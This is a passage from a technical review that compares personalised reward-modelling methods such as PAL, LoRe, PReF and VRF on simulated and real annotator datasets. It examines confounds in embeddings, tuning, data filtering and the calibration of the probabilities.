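Comparing personalised methods with each other removes much of this confound. Bose and colleagues compared LoRe, which gives each person a weighted sum of shared rewards, with PAL and variational preference learning (VPL). VPL turns a user's past answers into a vector of hidden traits, which the reward model takes as input along with the output being scored. They also fitted a pooled BTL reward, and all the methods used the same frozen 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

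One of the datasets Bose and colleagues used was PersonalLLM, which has 10,402 prompts with eight replies each, all scored by ten existing reward models. To simulate a user, they drew ten non-negative weights that add up to one and used the weighted sum of the ten scores as that user's utility. When the parameter α, which controls the weights, is 0.001, nearly every user's utility depends on just one reward model. Larger values of α spread the weight over more of them. Each comparison pairs the reply that the user likes best with the one they like least.

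There were 1,000 seen users with 45 comparisons each and 1,000 new users with nine each. The table shows the accuracy on new users.

| α | Pooled BTL | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| 0.01 | 87.2% | 84.1% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

PAL does no better than the pooled fit, even though the users disagree and PAL can give each of them different preferences. On seen users, it does 1.3 to 1.7 points worse. LoRe does better than every other method in all three settings.

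The way the users were built favours LoRe, because each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared rewards with non-negative weights, which is LoRe's formula. If the embeddings contain enough information to reproduce the ten scores, LoRe can represent every simulated user, while a distance model has to approximate them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LoRe works when its assumption is true, but it can't show which model's assumption is true of people.

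The methods are much closer on Reddit TL;DR, where Bose and colleagues used the original answers of 40 annotators rather than constructing the disagreement. They trained on 20 annotators and treated the other 20 as new users, with 50 answers from each. With 100 answers per seen user, accuracy over both groups was 60.0% for the pooled fit, 62.9% for VPL, 64.5% for PAL and 65.6% for LoRe. With 150 answers, the pooled fit rose to 63.7%, close to PAL's 64.1%, and LoRe reached 66.5%. The standard deviations over 20 random splits are a little over one point.

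Bose and colleagues conclude that PAL and VPL do well with few users but scale poorly to many. The results fit this explanation, but the two datasets differ in more than the number of users. In PersonalLLM, the answers come from a formula, each user gives fewer of them, and each pair has the widest possible gap in utility. Running the same comparison on 20 of the PersonalLLM users would show whether the number of users explains the results.

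### PReF and its simulated users

Shenfeld and colleagues report a much worse result for PAL. Their method, PReF, also uses a weighted sum of shared rewards but allows negative weights. They compared it with PAL and VPL on Attributes, a dataset they created with simulated users.

Attributes has seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose or concise, formal or informal, and humorous or serious. Each user prefers two traits from different pairs, which gives 84 possible users. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated each user by telling GPT-4o, for example, that it prefers verbose and formal responses. GPT-4o then judged 100 pairs of responses for each user, with each pair shown in both orders because language models can favour whichever response comes first. The table shows the results for new users by the number of answers each had given.

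| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The text describes them as AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a reward model separates pairs in which the user prefers the first reply from pairs in which they prefer the second. The caption describes them as win rates over the initial model's replies. A method with no useful information would score 50% on either measure, so PAL does little better than chance in both cases.

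These users also want either more or less of each trait, never a medium amount, which suits a linear method such as PReF. That can't be the main reason for PAL's low score, because an ideal point model can approximate linear preferences by placing the ideal point far away, and PAL handled a "more or less" preference well on the relabelled summaries.

The other results for PReF are about the value of personalisation. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, its AUC-ROC was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of a standard pooled reward model, on Attributes and on a version of PRISM with simulated annotators. A separate reward model for each person did poorly because it learned only from that person's answers. To match PReF on Attributes, it needed more than 500 comparisons per person, about 25 times as much data as PReF.

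Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with system prompts on the same version of PRISM. System prompts are instructions a language model reads before a conversation, and PRISM's participants had written theirs to describe how they wanted a model to behave. Replies that followed these prompts beat non-personalised replies 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five answers and 80.2% after ten. A language model judged all of these replies, so the figures measure how well each method pleased the simulated participants, not the people who wrote the prompts.

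Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, using the shared rewards learned from Attributes. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of replies so that PReF could estimate their weights. They then judged 15 more pairs, each made up of a standard GPT-4o reply and a personalised revision of it. The personalised replies won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This is encouraging because the shared rewards came entirely from simulated users. But revising a reply may improve it for everyone. A comparison with revisions chosen for a different volunteer would show how much of the gain comes from personalisation.

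### Tuning and re-implementation

PAL's poor results in other teams' experiments could also come from how those teams ran it. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each method eight tuning runs, which is an equal number but may not be enough for every method. They settled on a learning rate of 0.00001 for PAL and 0.001 for PReF and VPL, and trained each for 500 steps. In PAL's own experiments on summaries, the learning rate for the user weights was 0.005, which is 500 times the rate Shenfeld and colleagues list for PAL.

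If the low rate also applied to the user weights, PAL could hardly have personalised at all. Under Adam, a common training algorithm, each step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. After 500 steps, the parameters that set each user's weights would have moved by at most about 0.005, too little to noticeably shift any user from one prototype to another. One would then expect a score only slightly above chance, whatever the geometry.

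Bose and colleagues instead kept PAL's published settings, including separate learning rates for the network and the user weights, and chose only the number of prototypes by validation. This avoids accidental changes, but the settings came from a dataset with two groups of users and might not suit 1,000 users who follow ten different reward models. PAL's network also gives it far more parameters than LoRe, so the comparison changes model size as well as geometry. Their formula for PAL's size includes a vector of 4,096 numbers for each prototype, which suggests that they ran PAL-A rather than PAL-B, the recommended default.

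The choice of foundation model also affects accuracy. On the relabelled summaries, replacing a frozen OPT-350M with a frozen DistilBERT raised PAL-A's accuracy on seen users from 52.9% to 73.0%. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran PAL with OPT-350M, following its released code, but gave LoRe and the pooled BTL model embeddings of 4,096 numbers from a modern reward model. The table compares their results on the original Reddit TL;DR answers with those of Bose and colleagues, who gave all three methods the larger embeddings. Its figures are for new users, and both teams used 100 answers per seen user.

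| Method | All methods on the larger embeddings | PAL on OPT-350M, the others on larger embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled BTL | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 56.4% |
| LoRe | 66.2% | 68.4% |

PAL scores 5 points above the pooled fit in one study and 8 below it in the other. The studies may differ in more than their embeddings, since the pooled fit's score also changes by 4 points. But PAL's score differs by 8.5 points between them, while the gap between PAL and LoRe in the study with equal embeddings is only 1.3 points. Comparisons with unequal embeddings are therefore weak evidence about ideal points.

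The same caution applies to the tests by Xu and colleagues with simulated users. On HelpSteer2, they defined each user by weights on qualities that human annotators had rated. On new users, PAL reached 56.9% accuracy, the pooled fit 63.2% and LoRe 70.1%. The simulated preferences are weighted sums, as in PersonalLLM, so the formula and the embeddings both favour LoRe.

Some later versions of PAL are different methods under the same name. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) replaces each user's learned weights with a network that predicts the weights, so that PAL can handle people who have not answered any questions. It also uses a different type of language model and a different way of turning the model's outputs into an embedding, so this version's scores are little evidence of how well the original performs.

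### A test that would isolate geometry

A fair test of ideal point models against linear rewards needs people who want a medium amount of something. Suppose that replies are spread evenly between 100 and 500 words and that each person always picks the reply closer to their ideal length. A reward that is linear in length must either always favour the longer reply or always favour the shorter one. The table shows how often the better of these two rules predicts the person's choice.

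| Ideal length in words | Accuracy of the better linear rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 50% |
| 350 | 72% |
| 400 | 88% |
| 450 | 97% |
| 500 or more | 100% |

A dataset of people whose ideals are near the edge of the range could hardly distinguish the two models. People's ideals also have to differ, since otherwise a single shared reward would be enough.

Both models should use the same embeddings and about the same number of parameters. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, LoRe with five shared rewards has 20,480 shared parameters. An ideal point model that maps the embeddings linearly to five dimensions and places five prototypes there has 20,505. Both models give each person five weights. The ideal point model differs from LoRe mainly in its shared penalty on outputs far from the origin, which creates the peak. The researchers should not scale the output vectors to the same length, because the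 penalty would then have no effect.

LoRe may still do just as well if the embeddings contain a feature that behaves like the square of the length. That would show only that these embeddings make the explicit distance unnecessary, not that people lack ideal points.

Running the same two models on a second population with linear preferences would help explain a win for the ideal point model. If it won only on people whose ideals lie in the middle of the range, the likely reason would be its geometry, whereas a win on both populations would more plausibly come from better tuning. Researchers could also check whether each model recovers the preferences they gave the simulated users. Eldagla and colleagues do this for linear preferences by counting the users whose recovered direction is closer to their own true direction than to anyone else's. For ideal points, a comparable check is whether the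 reply that the fitted reward ranks first is about as long as the simulated user was set to prefer.

Nobody appears to have published this test. Chen and colleagues simulate suitable people but include no linear model with personal weights. Bose and colleagues use equal embeddings in their experiments on PersonalLLM, but their simulated users have linear preferences and the models differ greatly in size. Eldagla and colleagues also simulate users with linear preferences.

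*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares PAL, LoRe, PReF and VPL with its own ranking model on XRec, a dataset of personalised explanations for recommendations. The ranking model learns from scores that measure how much each candidate text overlaps with the one the user wrote, so the user's text acts as an ideal. But this ideal changes with every prompt, and the scores measure overlap in wording rather than distance between embeddings. The data therefore contain no fixed ideal that PAL could recover and a linear model could not.

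## Tests on comparisons from real annotators

Researchers don't know what real annotators want, so they can't check a fitted ideal point against the true one. They can only count how many held-out choices a reward model predicts correctly. A reward shared by all annotators can't predict every choice when they disagree, and the less they agree, the lower its maximum accuracy.

### The limit on a shared reward

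Suppose that two randomly chosen annotators agree on 70% of pairs. If annotators split 82 to 18 on every pair, a reward that always predicts the majority choice is right 82% of the time. If they are instead unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, two annotators still agree 70% of the time, but the same reward is right only 70% of the time. In general, if two annotators agree on a fraction a of pairs, the accuracy of always predicting the majority choice is between a and ½ + ½√(2a − 1).

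If a pooled model is right on only 60% of such pairs, disagreement explains at most 30 of its 40 percentage points of error. At least 10 points have other causes, such as poor embeddings or too little training data, which a developer could fix without personalizing the reward.

Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pair of replies. In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, two of the datasets below, participants start their own conversations, so two people rarely see the same pair, which makes the limit hard to estimate.

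### Pick-a-Pic with a single prototype

The Pick-a-Pic dataset contains more than 500,000 comparisons of AI-generated images. Chen and colleagues trained PAL on it using frozen embeddings from CLIP-H/14, a general model that maps texts and images into one space. They compared PAL with PickScore, which Pick-a-Pic's creators made by fine-tuning CLIP-H/14 on the first version of the dataset.

The second version extends the first, and the overlap complicates the comparison. Of the 18,391 test pairs in version 2 that were not ties, 10,587 also appear in the training or validation data of version 1. PAL-B was right on 79.3% of these pairs after training on version 1, but on 68.7% after training on version 2. Chen and colleagues therefore report the other 7,804 pairs separately.

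| Model | Training data | Trained parameters | Version 1 test | Version 2 test without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H/14 | No preference data | None | 59.2% | 62.6% |
| PickScore | Version 1 | 986 million | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| PAL-A | Version 1 | 8.4 million | 69.3% ± 0.6 | Not reported |
| PAL-B | Version 1 | 6.3 million | 71.1% ± 0.3 | 70.0% ± 0.4 |
| PAL-B | Version 2 | 6.3 million | Not reported | 70.5% ± 0.2 |

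PickScore is slightly ahead on version 1, and PAL-B leads by 2.0 to 2.5 points on the clean part of version 2. With 7,804 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so PAL-B's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. PAL-B also trains far fewer parameters and needed only one RTX 4090 graphics card, whereas PickScore's developers used eight larger A100s. The saving is only in training, because PAL-B still runs all of CLIP-H/14 to score an image.

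None of this is evidence for plural ideal points, because Chen and colleagues used only one prototype, which gives all users the same reward. Because they also trained the model with the logistic loss, the result is a pooled BTL fit. PAL-B and PickScore both multiply a text vector by an image vector, and both assume that everyone shares one utility, but their developers trained different parameters.

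The PAL-A result is more informative about geometry. PAL-A scored 1.8 points lower than PAL-B on version 1. The description of the experiment suggests that PAL-A also had one prototype and, if so, personalisation did not contribute to the gap. The result would then suggest that an explicit distance predicted these choices slightly less well than a scalar product, although the variants' different handling of the prompt could also explain the gap.

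### How instructions can remove disagreement

Chen and colleagues chose one prototype because they doubted that the labels contained much personal taste. They cite high agreement among Pick-a-Pic's users and argue that the creators of this and similar datasets gave annotators strict rubrics, so the labels reflect the rubrics' criteria rather than the annotators' own preferences. They add that some projects monitor annotators' performance. A few people also supplied much of the data in version 1 of Pick-a-Pic, where 234 of the 4,223 users gave about 135,000 training comparisons, an average of about 577 each.

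A rubric can hide differences in annotators' tastes. Suppose that 60% of annotators like short summaries and 40% like long ones. If the instructions ask which summary covers more of the post, nearly everyone picks the longer one, so adding a second prototype doesn't improve the model's fit. If they instead ask which summary the annotator would rather read, the longer one wins 40% of the time, and each annotator's answers show which group they belong to.

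Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should collect data in ways that bring out diverse opinions. The same result could also mean that one utility is adequate for tasks like this. If a developer wants images that match their prompts, or summaries without errors, the rubric defines the goal and an annotator who departs from it has made a mistake. A single BTL reward is then the right model, and a separate reward for each annotator would fit that annotator's errors. But if the reward model is meant to please users who never saw the rubric, agreement among annotators who followed it is not evidence that those users agree.

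The Pick-a-Pic results don't show which of the two readings is correct, because Chen and colleagues don't report fitting a model with two or more prototypes to the original labels. If adding a second prototype improved predictions for the same users, that would show that the labels contain individual differences despite the instructions.

Chen and colleagues also count the Reddit TL;DR summaries among the datasets with strict rubrics, but some individual variation seems to remain there. In experiments by Bose and colleagues on the original answers, LoRe beat the pooled fit by 2.8 to 5.6 points. This variation may not reflect taste, since two annotators who follow the same rubric may consistently weigh its criteria differently. For example, one might penalise omissions heavily and the other inaccuracies.

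### Chatbot Arena and PRISM

Taste should matter more in conversations that users start themselves. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from two sources of such conversations, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Chatbot Arena users write their own prompts and choose between replies from two anonymous models. PRISM participants hold five or six conversations with various models, focusing especially on values and controversial opinions, and rate the replies from 1 to 100.

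PRISM's comparisons depend partly on how researchers derive them from participants' ratings. Ryan and colleagues formed every possible pair from the replies at each turn and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. If a participant rates four replies 90, 70, 40 and 35, five of the six pairs remain. All five fit a single ranking because they come from the same four numbers, so they contain less information than five separate choices and can't reveal circular preferences.

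Ryan and colleagues also filtered both datasets for testing personalisation. They kept users with at least five comparisons, used GPT-4o-mini to select questions where personal taste could matter, and kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. This left 1,338 comparisons from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 16,705 from 723 PRISM users. The last filter removes pairs where one reply is plainly better. It may also favour pairs of about equally good replies, where a person's choice is partly chance.

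The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons with 95% confidence intervals. "BTL with personas" is the pooled model with a short description of the user added to its input. A language model wrote each description from that user's earlier choices. Users with too few comparisons have no description.

| Data | Language model | Pooled BTL | PAL | BTL with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Llama 3B | 69.0% ± 5.3 | 60.6% ± 5.6 | 69.0% ± 5.5 |
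| Chatbot Arena | Llama 8B | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 67.3% ± 5.5 |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama 70B | 71.5% ± 5.1 | Not run | 72.2% ± 5.3 |
| PRISM | Llama 3B | 61.7% ± 1.7 | 56.8% ± 1.8 | 61.5% ± 1.8 |
| PRISM | Llama 8B | 64.3% ± 1.7 | 54.2% ± 1.7 | 63.1% ± 1.7 |
| PRISM | Llama 70B | 63.5% ± 1.7 | Not run | 64.0% ± 1.7 |

PAL does 5 to 12 points worse than the pooled fit. On PRISM, the intervals are far enough apart to rule out chance. VPL and group preference optimisation (GPO) also do worse than the pooled fit in every setting where Ryan and colleagues ran them. GPO predicts a person's choices from embeddings of their earlier choices. Ryan and colleagues did not test LoRe or PReF.

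The pooled model was trained on far more data, however. It doesn't need earlier comparisons from the same user, so Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, which contain many users with too few earlier comparisons for the personalised methods. They report about 23,000 training entries for Chatbot Arena, 17 times the size of the entire filtered set, and about 43,500 for PRISM. Pooling has a real advantage here, since a developer can use every comparison collected. But because the personal rewards were fitted to far fewer comparisons than the pooled reward, PAL's deficit is weak evidence against ideal points.

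The last column is a fairer test of whether information about the person helps, because the BTL model is otherwise the same. The descriptions change accuracy by −1.2 to +0.7 points, well within the intervals.

Personal information helped more when Ryan and colleagues used a language model as the judge without training it on either dataset. On PRISM, the 70B model was right 54.4% of the time with no information about the user and 57.8% of the time with examples of the user's earlier choices, each with an interval of about 1.2 points. Some of this gain may not be personal, since anyone's choices can show an untrained judge what people in the dataset generally like. That would explain why the gain disappears in a BTL model that has learned those general preferences from thousands of comparisons. Giving the judge another user's examples would show how much of the gain is personal.

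The descriptions contain some information about the individual. PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each description matched what its user had written. It found a strong match for 56.1% of the 70B model's descriptions, compared with 46% to 47% for descriptions paired with random users.

More comparisons per person might make personal rewards more useful. On Chatbot Arena, the judge's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison from the user, between 2 and 15 comparisons. Ryan and colleagues note that most of their users supplied fewer than 25 comparisons, whereas a company could learn from hundreds of conversations with each user. They know of no public dataset on that scale.

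### The same language model for every method

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* compares the pooled fit, PAL and LoRe on more equal terms. All the methods use the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and each was tuned by its own published procedure. The table shows accuracy on real annotators' choices, with the variation over five random seeds. The TL;DR columns differ in the number of training comparisons for each user seen in training.

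| Data | Users | Pooled BTL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons | Seen | 59.9% ± 0.7 | 60.4% ± 0.7 | 61.6% ± 0.5 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons | New | 59.0% ± 0.7 | 59.1% ± 0.3 | 61.0% ± 0.6 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons | Seen | 61.5% ± 0.6 | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 62.3% ± 0.8 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons | New | 60.4% ± 0.6 | 60.6% ± 0.4 | 61.0% ± 0.7 |
| PRISM | Seen | 60.0% ± 0.7 | 60.8% ± 0.4 | 60.4% ± 1.0 |
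| PRISM | New | 60.2% ± 0.9 | 60.8% ± 0.9 | 59.7% ± 0.9 |

PAL beats the pooled fit in all six rows, but by only 0.1 to 0.8 points. LoRe does best on TL;DR and PAL does best on PRISM, again by small margins. PAL's large deficit on PRISM in Ryan and colleagues' tests therefore probably comes from differences in data and implementation. The gaps are also too small to give a clear reason to prefer either distances or weighted sums.

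These experiments also reverse an earlier result on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users follow LoRe's formula. Bose and colleagues kept the language model frozen and found that LoRe did much better than the pooled fit. Here the language model is trained together with the shared rewards, and the pooled fit correctly predicts 90.5% of the choices of new users with the most diverse preferences, compared with 89.3% for PAL and 88.6% for LoRe. If this difference in training can reverse the ranking even when LoRe's formula is known to be correct, a difference of one or two percentage points on real annotators is weak evidence about which formula describes them.

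The paper introduces variational reward factorization (VRF), which combines parts of both approaches. VRF represents each person as a normal distribution over possible positions, which narrows as the person answers more questions. The shared prototypes are also normal distributions. A person's reward is a weighted sum of the prototypes' reward functions, as in LoRe, with more weight on the prototypes closer to that person. VRF measures the distance between a person and the prototypes, while an ideal point model measures the distance between a person and an output.

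VRF reaches 62.1% on seen PRISM users and 61.6% on new ones, about 1 point above PAL. On TL;DR, with 150 comparisons per seen user, it reaches 63.3% on seen users and 62.4% on new ones, about 1 point above LoRe in both cases. VRF's advantage on PRISM is largest for new users who have given only one answer, where it beats PAL, the next best method, by 1.9 points. The prototypes and their normal distributions seem to help most when the data contain little information about the individual.

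### Poor probabilities from a pooled fit

The VRF experiments also test the pooled BTL model's probabilities, and the results on real annotators are poor. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on held-out choices, where lower is better. A model that assigns 50% to every choice scores 0.693.

| Data | Pooled BTL | VRF |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons | 0.757 | 0.686 |
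| TL;DR, 150 comparisons | 0.728 | 0.720 |

On TL;DR, the BTL probabilities score worse by this measure than a constant 50% would, because the model assigns too high a probability to its wrong picks. It still picks the right summary about 60% of the time. Giving each of its picks a probability of 60% would score about 0.67, better than the fitted probabilities on either dataset.

This supports the distinction that Sun and colleagues draw between ordering outputs and predicting probabilities. It does not show that the logistic link is wrong, because overfitting can also make rewards too large. In that case, dividing all the rewards by a constant greater than one would move the probabilities closer to 50% without changing the predicted choices. VRF improves the probabilities partly by reducing its confidence when the shared reward functions disagree about a pair. The test doesn't include PAL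 or LoRe, so it can't separate the effect of this adjustment from the effect of personal rewards.

### Labels based on written criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 test pairs. Each question comes from a real person, along with a list of points that a reply to that person should address. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that covers these points and one that avoids them. The first counts as preferred, so the labels are not the person's own choices. Five annotators then rated both replies. The preferred replies averaged at least 4.84 out of 5 in each subject area for meeting the person's criteria, and the others averaged at most 1.49.

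The annotators also found the preferred replies somewhat better in general. On questions about society and culture, for example, they gave the preferred replies 4.97 for helpfulness and the others 4.30. A shared reward can use this difference, and the best model without information about the user was right on about 76% of pairs in its best subject area. Given the criteria, Gemini-3-Flash was right on at least 97.8% of pairs in every area.

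The test includes only the altered version of PAL, in which a network predicts each person's weights, here from their recent posts. Each person in the benchmark has only one question, so there are no earlier answers to fit the weights to.

| Model | Profile of the user | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTL, Llama 3B | No | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
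| BTL, Llama 3B | Yes | 68.0% | 68.6% | 69.1% |
| PAL, Llama 3B | No | 57.2% | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| PAL, Llama 3B | Yes | 50.7% | 50.9% | 56.4% |
| BTL, Llama 8B | No | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| BTL, Llama 8B | Yes | 60.7% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL, Llama 8B | No | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| PAL, Llama 8B | Yes | 52.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% |

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results, but with 767 to 1,074 pairs in each area, the 95% margins are about 3 points. Most of PAL's deficits are larger than that. The rows without a profile don't test personalisation, because without one the network can't predict different weights for different people. Adding a profile improves PAL's results with the 8B model but worsens them with the 3B model.

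All these models learned from Ryan and colleagues' filtered Chatbot Arena comparisons, which come from only 131 users. The weight-predicting network therefore had few examples of how a person's history relates to their preferences, and it had to apply what it learned to a different kind of question. This is a plausible reason for the poor scores that is unrelated to distances. The labels are also of little use for testing ideal points, because every criterion requires covering a topic and none favours a medium amount of anything.

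### From predicted choices to better replies

Developers train reward models to improve a language model's output, but accuracy on comparisons is only a rough guide to how well they do so. *Personalized RewardBench* tested six shared reward models by having each choose the best of 16 replies from a small language model. Another language model then scored the chosen replies against the person's criteria. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the quality of their choices was 0.26 for accuracy on the paper's own benchmark and 0.09 for accuracy on the filtered Chatbot Arena or PRISM data. The paper presents 0.26 as an advantage for its benchmark, but with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

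InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy of the six models in every subject area, at 49% to 59%, yet its picks were second best. The accuracy gaps of less than a percentage point between PAL and the pooled fit in the VRF experiments may therefore make no difference to users, or a larger difference than the accuracies suggest.

Measuring the effect on users directly is difficult because, as Bose and colleagues point out, the people in an existing dataset are not available to judge new replies. Researchers usually rely on language models as evaluators instead. Bose and colleagues warn that developers typically train these evaluators with a single BTL reward, which makes them favour majority tastes. An evaluator could then give a personal reward a low score because it serves a minority well. Tests with volunteers, like the one Shenfeld and colleagues ran with 28 people, avoid this problem.

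Personal rewards need relatively little computation. In the VRF experiments, fitting one new user's weights took between 83 and 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF, after the language model had processed the user's comparisons. At 114 milliseconds each, a million users would take about 32 hours on one machine, and a developer could divide the work among several. VRF predicts the weights instead of fitting them, which takes 0.6 milliseconds per user. All four methods still need comparisons from each new user.
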